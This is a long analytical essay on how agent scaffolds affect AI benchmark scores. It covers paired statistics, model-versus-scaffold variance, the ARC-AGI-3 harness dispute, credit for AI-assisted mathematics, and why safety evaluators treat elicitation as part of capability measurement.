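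Comparing scaffolds on the same tasks gives a much more precise estimate of the difference between them. Much of the uncertainty in a single score comes from whether the sample happened to contain easy or hard tasks, and that affects both scaffolds alike. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. MiniMax M2.5 passed 46% of the tasks in OpenCode and 38% in Goose. The 95% interval for that eight-point difference would run from about −11 to +27 points if the scores came from separate samples, but pairing the results by task narrows it to 0 to 18.

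The standard error of the difference in score between two runs on the same tasks is roughly √(q ÷ n), where n is the number of tasks and q is the share on which the runs disagree. On the hardest tasks in Liu and Han's comparison of three coding scaffolds, q was typically 13%, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points for 45 tasks. On 445 other tasks, q was 7% to 8% with one of their models, which gives about 1.3 points.

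Pairing does not remove the agents' own randomness. With that same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Liu and Han could have published a scaffold effect from the second run alone, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

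Large score differences can come from very small samples. In their study of measurement confounds, Zhang and colleagues changed only the scaffold around GPT-4o on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and its score moved by 26.7 points, or four tasks. Even if the higher-scoring scaffold passed every task the other did plus four more, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

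### Large differences

Starace found the 28-point difference mentioned earlier by running five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Each combination had three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder questions. On the harder ones, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop of reasoning and action and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

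Those figures leave out runs that crashed because of a software fault. The fault mostly affected Anthropic's models in the two more structured scaffolds, and counting the crashed runs as failures cuts the largest difference for Opus to 14 points. Leaving them out is reasonable, since the fault had nothing to do with the design of the scaffolds, but it could inflate the structured scaffolds' scores if crashes happened more often on difficult questions.

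Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Excluding the crashed runs, these were the differences in points between the best and worst scaffold for each of the three Anthropic models.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (strongest) | 3 | 28 |

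The prediction held for the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest model was the most sensitive to the scaffold. A statistical test over all five models confirmed that the scaffold's effect varied from model to model. Starace still rejected the prediction, because Opus gained more from structure than most of the others did. A benchmark that is easy for a strong model may therefore give the false impression that the scaffold no longer matters.

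The 28-point difference reflects tools as well as workflow, because the simple loop had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The two structured scaffolds are easier to compare because they had identical tools. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder questions, the one that wrote a complete plan before starting scored 86.0%, and the one with a rater scored 75.2%.

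CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. An entry using Claude Code achieved a near-perfect score on the original benchmark, while Claude Opus had scored 42% in a plainer scaffold. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then corrected faulty tasks, removed shortcuts and tested agents on a new set of 39 tasks. Their comparison used CORE-Agent as the generic scaffold.

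| Model | Scaffold from the model's maker | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 100% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex) | 51.3% | 84.6% |

Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by three tasks with Opus 4.5 and lost by three with Opus 4.6. The largest difference was with GPT-5.4, which passed 37 tasks in Codex and 20 in CORE-Agent. The effect of switching scaffolds differed by even more between models. Replacing OpenCode with CORE-Agent added 18 points for Opus 4.6 and subtracted 33 for GPT-5.4. The models' reasoning settings also varied, which may explain part of this difference. More than half of CORE-Agent's failures came from calculating the wrong quantity, whereas most of OpenCode's came from running out of time or failing to install software.

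The widest gap mostly reflects how the agent submits its fix rather than how well it repairs software. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, connected a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw to a benchmark of 350 bug reports in two ways, using the model GLM 5.1 both times. OpenClaw scored 19.3% with a bare connection and 71.2% with a full one (19.1% and 73.4% in an earlier version of the paper). The bare connection required the model to write its patch as text, where one wrong line number can make the patch unusable. The full connection let the model edit the files and then built the patch from the changes.

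With the bare connection, 69.1% of patches could not be applied to the code at all. Among those that could, about

19.3 ÷ 30.9 ≈ 62%

fixed the bug, compared with about 72% for the full connection. The bugs with usable patches may have been easier than average, but most of the 52-point difference evidently came from delivering the repair rather than finding it.

*EverydayBench* (2026) reports a large difference between scaffolds that people use. On its 77 tasks, which include looking things up, making plans and producing documents, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. The gap between Codex and Qwen Code is unlikely to be chance. The comparison would be noisiest if the two had passed entirely different tasks, and even then the 15-task gap would be more than two and a half standard errors.

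### Small differences in success, large ones in cost

Liu and Han's study remains the most careful evidence that the choice of scaffold often matters little. Replacing the model changed the outcome of 26% of the hardest tasks. Replacing the scaffold changed half as many, as did rerunning the agent without changes. The files the agent edited also depended mostly on the model. On a scale where 1 means that two runs edited identical sets of files, runs in the same scaffold scored 0.80, runs in different scaffolds 0.79, and runs with different models 0.74.

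The result also held outside bug repair. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than two points between any two scaffolds on 400 spreadsheet tasks. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code had the highest score in one run and the lowest in the next. They also cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

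Costs varied much more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost 3.2 times as much per attempt as the cheapest in one run and 4.0 times as much in another. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. One reason is that a scaffold sends its instructions and tool descriptions with every model call. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

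However, the lightest scaffold is not always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps where Claude Code took 104, and it used the most tokens. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three scaffolds' costs per attempt differed by only 8%.

Vats and Golev also found, on Terminal-Bench Pro, that the scaffold affected token use far more than success. For a given model, the three scaffolds' success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, and only that largest difference came close to statistical significance. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose passed 48% of tasks and used about 28,000 tokens per success, while OpenCode passed 50% and used about 1.15 million. Part of this fortyfold difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, because Goose reports only a single total. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that in a third comparison, HarnessTax, the scaffold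 also affected cost far more than success. The best combination of model and scaffold in HarnessTax succeeded in 97.8% of attempts, which left little room for a better scaffold to show an advantage.

An average difference close to zero can also hide sizeable effects in opposite directions. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own scaffold and in deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with models from many companies. The model attempted 80 tasks twice in each scaffold, and all the tasks were private or newer than its training data. It averaged 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5.

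Of the 80 tasks, 61 came from a company's code repositories and 19 were programming-contest problems. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the contest problems. Weighting each difference by its share of the tasks gives

(61 ÷ 80) × (−9.0) + (19 ÷ 80) × 23.7 ≈ −6.9 + 5.6,

which is the −1.25 average apart from rounding. Counted in tasks, Anthropic's scaffold solved 5.5 fewer of one kind and 4.5 more of the other, a net loss of one task in 80. (The halves arise because each scaffold had two attempts.)

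The overall result therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Contest problems made up 24% of them. If they had made up more than about 28%, Anthropic's scaffold would have scored higher overall, and with equal numbers of both kinds of task it would have led by about seven points.

Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The contest advantage is based on 19 problems, and its interval runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points. When Arjmandi randomly shuffled the two labels among the tasks, a contrast this strong appeared only about 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi could have divided the tasks in other ways, and the pool deliberately included many tasks on which two agents had disagreed in an earlier round. GPT-5.5 didn't show the pattern. It solved every contest problem in both scaffolds, and its results on the repository tasks were about the same in both.

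### Shares of variance

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimates the ability behind each of 166 coding-agent runs and attributes 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing. These figures are unreliable because 93 models appeared in only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds with only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, no analysis can separate their effects without making assumptions.

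The more trustworthy estimate uses only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran with at least two models. In this estimate, the model accounts for 81% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. Because variance is a squared quantity, the scaffold's influence is greater than 14% may suggest. After taking square roots, a typical difference between scaffolds was about 40% as large as a typical difference between models. A scaffold's effect also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in EPAM's scaffold, but GPT-4o had one of its worst results there, scoring 26% compared with 38% or 39% in Agentless and AutoCodeRover.

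Zheng and colleagues' benchmark provides a check on those shares because they tested each of seven scaffolds with each of three models. Each combination attempted all 350 bugs three times. These are the average scores.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
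| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent after a Meta-Harness search | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

Under the method from the two-by-two example, models account for 77% of the variance, scaffolds for 18% and the interaction between them for 5%. These figures are close to the estimate in *Model or Scaffold?*. Both estimates put the scaffold's share far above the 1.5% of explained variance that Ríos-García and colleagues found for two simple loops on scientific tasks. As an example of the interaction, replacing nanobot with Hermes Agent adds 10.3 points with the Qwen model but only 2.1 with the DeepSeek model.

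Hermes Agent was the best scaffold for all three models, and GenericAgent was the worst. A scaffold can evidently be better in general, at least among these seven and on this kind of task, though Liu and Han found no consistent winner. The search that improved GenericAgent used the same bugs as the final test, so its gains of 2.8 to 6.6 points may be inflated.

### Whether different scaffolds rank models alike

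Someone choosing a model wants to know whether the model that leads in one scaffold would also lead in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with generalizability theory, which educational researchers use to study exams. An exam is reliable if the candidates would rank in much the same order with different questions and different examiners. Here the models are the candidates and the scaffolds are the examiners.

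Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and split the variation in success into separate sources. They define the agreement between two scaffolds that test the same models on the same n tasks as

(V_model + V_task ÷ n) ÷ (V_model + V_task ÷ n + V_pair + V_rest ÷ n).

V_model is the variation between models that stays the same across tasks and scaffolds. V_task is the variation from particular models suiting particular tasks, V_pair is the variation from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and V_rest is all other variation, including chance. A value near 1 means that the two scaffolds would rank the models almost identically. If the value is near 0, the ranking under one scaffold is little help in predicting the ranking under the other. The formula leaves out a scaffold's general quality because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their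 order.

Agreement ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, so changing the scaffold could produce a substantially different ranking on some benchmarks but would barely change it on others.

Adding tasks does little for the weak benchmarks, because V_pair is not divided by n. Suppose V_pair is as large as V_model. With an unlimited supply of tasks, agreement between two scaffolds would still be only 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging over several scaffolds does help. With k of them, the best attainable reliability for a ranking of models is

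V_model ÷ (V_model + V_pair ÷ k),

which in this example is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings they studied by at most 0.097.

In the same data, reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models alone. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide for someone buying a finished agent but mislead someone who plans to put the model into a different scaffold.

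The low figures are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Nine of the benchmarks come from one public leaderboard, and none of those nine had more than three scaffolds. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models and two scaffolds were tested in only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, only two of 24 models did. Estimates from such sparse data depend heavily on statistical assumptions, and Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that single benchmarks contain too few scaffolds for precise estimates.

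Some evidence also suggests that model rankings are stable across scaffolds. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks in which scores shifted with the scaffold but the order of the models mostly held. In Zheng and colleagues' table, the three models rank in the same order under all seven scaffolds, but their scores are far apart. On CORE-Bench, however, GPT-5.4 solved one more task than Opus 4.6 in OpenCode and 19 fewer in CORE-Agent. Rankings are probably least dependable between models of similar strength, which is where people most want them.

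### Broken scaffolds, working scaffolds and the choice of tasks

The results may conflict partly because some studies compare a broken scaffold with a working one, while others compare competent scaffolds with each other. The two connections in Zheng and colleagues' study are the clearest case of something broken. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work such as email and scheduling, also supports this explanation. It tested four models, each in its maker's own scaffold and in OpenClaw. The makers' scaffolds led by 2 to 29 points without the benchmark's optional support, and by 1 to 6 points when both scaffolds had it.

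Zheng and colleagues' crossed table also shows how much the differences between scaffolds depend on GenericAgent, which works but is extremely economical. With the DeepSeek model, it cost $12 to run on all 350 tasks, compared with $36 for Hermes Agent. Excluding the two versions of GenericAgent reduces the range between the best and worst scaffold from 24.3 to 10.3 points with Qwen, from 10.2 to 4.4 with GLM and from 10.2 to 5.6 with DeepSeek. It also reduces the scaffolds' share of the variance from 18% to 6%. Dropping the lowest scores will narrow any range, but the size of these reductions means that one economical design was responsible for most of the variation between scaffolds.

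That explanation does not fit *EverydayBench*, where all four scaffolds are working products and the scores still range from 13% to 32%. The choice of tasks explains this range better. To repair a bug, an agent mainly needs to read files, edit them and run commands, and even the simplest coding scaffold allows that. Everyday requests may require a good search tool or a way to produce a polished document. Codex passed 38% of the tasks that required a customised deliverable, while none of the other three passed more than 15%, though there were only 13 such tasks.

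Test conditions also matter. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a coding agent to a context window of 20,480 tokens, which fills up quickly during a repair. One version of the scaffold kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The agent solved 72 of 169 bugs with the second version and 43 with the first. The second version also did better with three other models.

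Liu and Han gave their agents a larger context window, and trimming their history made much less difference. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent, which never trims its history, ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. But the other two scaffolds, which do trim it, failed most of those tasks too.

Differences between scaffolds can also cancel out across the kinds of task in a single benchmark, as they may have in Arjmandi's results. Vats and Golev found almost no overall difference between OpenHands and OpenCode, but on tasks that involved writing a new program, OpenHands passed 11 of 16 attempts, while OpenCode and the third scaffold each passed six. With eight task categories and so few attempts, this gap could easily be luck, but a larger study could check it.

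It is less clear whether a model works best in its own maker's scaffold. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "home-field advantage" for closed models on long tasks such as building a game. Arjmandi found no overall advantage for either Anthropic's or OpenAI's scaffold. In Liu and Han's larger set of bugs, Claude Code led by about two points with Claude Opus 5.5, but the lead was not significant after correction. Any advantage may come from tools or instructions that other scaffolds could copy, as the narrowing gap on *ClawsBench* suggests.

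The studies support both explanations. A scaffold has a large effect when it lacks something the task requires, such as a reliable way to submit a patch, a suitable tool or enough room for the conversation. Among scaffolds that supply those things, most differences on bug repair are a few points. Some differences are larger, including the 11 points for Gemini on GAIA and the 10 points between Hermes Agent and nanobot with Qwen. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran six scaffolds with three small models on 100 bugs and similarly found that a scaffold that did well with one model did not reliably do well with another.

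### What a paper should report before it claims a gain

These results suggest that a paper claiming a scaffold raised a score should report several things besides the equal-budget baseline and fresh tasks discussed earlier.

- The exact versions and settings of the model and both scaffolds, including tools, time limits, the size of the context window and how much the model may reason. If one of these changed along with the scaffold, the paper should say so and test it separately.
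- The share of runs that ended in an unusable patch, a failed tool call or a timeout. A high share in the older scaffold may mean that its connection to the benchmark was faulty.
- The result for every task in both scaffolds, so that readers can calculate a paired interval, along with at least one unchanged rerun of each.
- Separate gains for two or more models, preferably from different companies. A claim that the scaffold helps one model more than another also needs an interval for the difference between the gains.
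- Results for each kind of task, with the categories chosen before the experiment.
- The cost, and how the authors counted tokens. Arjmandi had to withdraw an estimate that the neutral scaffold cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Opus, because the software had counted reused text twice. The corrected figure is 1.3 to 1.6 times, and some spending went unrecorded.

The number of tasks depends on the size of the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

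n ≈ 7.8 × q ÷ d²

tasks, where q is again the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. If q is 13%, a four-point gain requires about 640 tasks and a two-point gain about 2,500. SWE-bench Verified has 500, so one run of each scaffold could reliably detect a gain of about four and a half points, but not much less.

Repeated runs can make up for a shortage of tasks when most of the disagreement comes from the agents' own randomness, as it seems to have in Liu and Han's study. Five runs of each scaffold on 130 tasks would then be about as informative as one run on 640.

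Testing two models with two scaffolds, twice per combination, takes eight passes through a benchmark. This doesn't have to be expensive. At the prices Liu and Han used, one pass through 445 bugs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost about 65 yuan.

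## Who gets the credit for a result, the model or the system

Much of the argument over scaffold papers comes from a wider disagreement about whether an ability belongs to the trained model or to the whole agent. People can accept every measurement in a paper and still disagree about this. If abilities belong to the model, a scaffold only gives people access to what the model could already do. Defenders of compound systems think they belong to the whole agent, so a better scaffold makes a more capable system.

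### Three claims about ability

Someone who writes that a model "can" fix a certain kind of bug may be making any of three claims.

To show that a model can do a task unaided, a tester needs tasks the model has not seen, a plain prompt and a single reply, with no tools, retries or hints. This test won't work for tasks that require the model to take actions. The closest substitute is a minimal scaffold, chosen in advance and used for every model.

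*The model can do it in some scaffold.* This is much easier to prove than to disprove. One well-documented success is enough, while a failure may only mean that the tester chose a poor scaffold. The claim concerns

max over H of score(M, H),

and the best score anyone has measured is a lower bound on that maximum, apart from luck. But the claim is empty without some limit on H, since a scaffold that contains the answers will pass the test with any model, or with none. A tester should therefore keep the test tasks from the scaffold's author, and check that the score collapses when a simple script replaces the model.

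The claim "this system does it" covers the model, the scaffold and any people who help. To support it, researchers need to run the system repeatedly on typical tasks and state the versions, the cost and the human help. They don't have to divide the credit, but the claim may stop being true when the model or the scaffold changes.

### An Olympiad paper with two titles

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Huang and Yang (2025) report in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that Google's model produced correct proofs for five of that year's six problems. The problems were days old, so the model could not have seen them in training.

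The title credits the model, but the paper describes a scaffold around it.

1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that stresses rigour over getting the final answer.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as a verifier and lists errors and gaps.
4. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from the list.
5. The model revises the solution, which goes back to the verifier.
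6. The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times, and rejects it if serious errors persist.

Huang and Yang found that the first drafts were mostly poor. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always ran out, so some of the gain came from the second step giving it another 32,768. A different scaffold might have used that extra computation just as well.

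People also helped by giving hints. For Problems 1 and 2, the first two versions of the paper included only solutions found after a hint to use induction on one and analytic geometry on the other. A version dated 31 July added solutions found without hints, which took more attempts. Until then, the evidence for those two problems came from a system that included a person who knew which method to try.

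By October the paper had a new title, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. The final version reports that the pipeline solved five problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Picking the best of 32 candidate solutions from the same models had scored only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%.

The new title fits this evidence better, since the same pipeline worked with models from three companies. "Model-agnostic" is still too strong, because all three were among the strongest models of their time. GPT-5 also came out after the contest, so its training data could have included the problems. Picking the best of 32 solutions is itself a simple scaffold, so the comparison does not show what the models could do unaided. The two methods may also have used different amounts of compute. The July version says only that the procedure ran "some number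 of times".

The old title was also defensible if "capable" meant capable in some scaffold. Huang and Yang describe turning a model's "latent capabilities" into proofs, and apart from the hints, all the mathematics came from the model. A sceptic can cite this as proof that the ability was already there, while a defender of the scaffold can point to the large gap between the pipeline's score and the model's best-of-32 score.

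### Why ARC Prize keeps custom scaffolds off its main leaderboard

A benchmark's organisers have to choose which of the three claims their scores should support. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games played on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. If a typical successful human takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a, the agent scores

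min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

for that level. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets 1%.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it would not use a custom scaffold for official scores because it wants to show the public how close models are to general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as the ability to handle problems a system was not designed for. If a scaffold is written for the benchmark's games, the score also reflects its author's understanding of them. As an extreme example, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

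The foundation also hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on familiar games does not carry over to new ones.

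That is good evidence that a scaffold may fail on a new game. But the game with the 97.1% score is not among the three the researchers were given, so the scaffold seems to have carried over to at least one game it was not built for.

The ARC Prize foundation does value scaffold research. It welcomes "novel wrappers around frontier models" in the rules of its *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard*, although "wrapper" is rarely used favorably. Its competition also pays for such work. The Tufa Labs entry that won the first milestone has a small open model play the games by writing and running Python code.

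Official scores count everything behind a company's programming interface (API) as part of the model, including any undisclosed tools. *ARC-AGI-3* expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to end up behind the API, as step-by-step reasoning did. An idea could then count as outside help one year and as part of the model the next, even if it does the same thing.

### The objection from OpenAI

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its developers because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning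 behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The objection is strong because neither setting contains any advice about puzzles, and OpenAI uses both in its own products. The official test was described as using no harness, but it used a scaffold that suited this model badly. That choice also fits poorly with the aim of treating models like human testers, who could remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

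ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. These are the scores on private games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
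|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, it hardly mattered, and the small differences between scores could be due to chance because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once. Extra spending does not explain the adapter's advantage, because its best run cost about $19,000 and the best Standard run cost about $26,000.

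News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different scaffolds, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra's best score leads Sol's by

62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points,

and the adapter adds another 37.2. Starting with the scaffold could divide the total differently, but that calculation needs Sol's score with the adapter on the same private games. TNW's headline overcorrects, since more than half of the gap remains when both models use the same scaffold.

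According to Noqta, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, distinguishes scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general settings open to all of a company's customers. Official results allow only the general settings. Plenty of software falls between the two, including Strands Agents' general toolkit for building agents. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the toolkit, compared with 30.16% without it. Outside developers can run only the public games, while official scores come from private ones, so the two figures may not describe the same test.

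These cases also show what a company should disclose along with a score. OpenAI names the model, its reasoning setting, the set of games and the two changes, and gives scores before and after. That is enough for another team to repeat the comparison, though the headline figure does not show how much each change contributed. ARC Prize also reports the cost of every run and publishes replays. When it let Astra write and run code in a more elaborate scaffold, it attributed the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such tools. Labeling the 99.9% the same way would have been easy and would have prevented much of the confusion over it.

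### Who formalised the enormous theorem

Credit is harder to divide when many agents work under human direction. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days. The agents translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

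The result has about 43.1 million lines, or

43.1 million ÷ 24 ≈ 1.8 million lines a day.

The project credits 31 people. Without the agents, each would have had to write about 58,000 lines a day, so the agents evidently wrote nearly all of the lines. But a line count doesn't measure how much the agents depended on people to plan the work.

The agents probably depended considerably on human work. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), shows the initial blueprint that people gave them, which draws on 139 papers and books. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), describes the work as divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Most of the mathematics came from the original papers.

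The translation exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, the most serious of them in the argument for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that a key step in a 1986 proof was false, and credits AI with discovering both the gap and the new theorem that filled it. But it also reports that the repair involved the group theorists Lyons and Solomon and built on a theory Solomon had published in 1976. Another Chinese report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), more cautiously credits the agents with taking part in constructing the new result. Axiom writes that "the work" produced it, which leaves open who deserves the credit.

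The recommended citation for the project lists 31 people and no models. Eight are mathematical contributors and 26 are engineering contributors, including four who are both, and the remaining person is the principal investigator. Leaving the models out doesn't mean they contributed nothing, because authors are also responsible for the work, and a model can't take responsibility for an error.

There is strong evidence that Axiom's people, agents and software together formalised the theorem, and Lean's check shows that the proof is correct whoever wrote each part. This evidence does not show that a model alone could have done the same from a stack of papers. To separate the contributions, Axiom could repeat a sample of the milestones with a different model, with a single agent in a simple loop, and with a much sketchier blueprint. If the single agent did nearly as well given enough time, the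 elaborate organisation mainly made the work faster. If most milestones failed with the sketchier blueprint, the people who planned the work deserve more of the credit.

### Why safety evaluators care about scaffolds

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities have a different reason to care about scaffolds. If they report that a model cannot carry out a harmful task, and someone later succeeds by adding a few tools and retries, they have missed the danger they were testing for. They need to know what a model can do in the best scaffold available, including scaffolds that other people might build after its release. A low score in one weak scaffold doesn't show this, so evaluators treat elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, as part of the measurement.

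METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. One is a simple loop based on ReAct. The other, Triframe, has an adviser suggest a strategy before each action, generates several possible actions, and carries out the one that a group of raters scores highest.

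Many people suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) tested this by comparing Claude Code with the simple loop on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

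To check this comparison, METR rescored runs with the companies' scaffolds that had failed only because the scoring code rejected correct answers containing spaces or line breaks. It also searched for cheating, and gave Claude Code four times as many tokens in case it had run short. The time horizon barely changed. METR still thought that small improvements, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might help the companies' scaffolds moderately. The study therefore makes it unlikely that these two models' time horizons were greatly understated, but it can't rule out a modest understatement.

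A later critique on the forum LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed between April and December 2025 came from the scaffolds Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It also complains that METR does not test these scaffolds, but a reply on METR's behalf points out that METR had tested both.

The programmers' impression may still be right. Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex ended its runs with offers to a nonexistent user. A scaffold could make a programmer working with a model much more productive but add nothing when the model works alone. If so, METR's kind of test would suit evaluators worried about an agent acting alone, but evaluators worried about a person misusing a model would need tests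 that include the person.

Better scaffolds can't fix a test that is too easy. The same LessWrong reply concedes that Opus 4.6's time horizon was already too long for METR to measure accurately, because METR had too few long tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

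### Trivial to a reviewer, serious to an evaluator

A reviewer might call a scaffolding gain trivial while a safety evaluator treats the same gain as a real capability. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each with a probability of 80%. Its chance of finishing is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Now suppose the agent can tell when a step has failed and may try it once more. If the attempts are independent, each step succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and the chance of finishing becomes

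0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%.

Reviewers judge what people have learned, and a paper that reported this gain would teach them almost nothing. The gain still matters to an evaluator, who is judging what somebody could do and would understate the agent's chance of success by a factor of six if they left out retries.

The same reasoning applies when a scaffold only makes occasional successes more reliable, as Kim and colleagues found for much of the gain from Meta-Harness. A sceptic can fairly say that the model already had the ability, and one success is enough for someone who can try a hundred times. But someone planning a long task needs reliability at every step, so evaluators have to consider both whether the model can succeed and how reliably it does.

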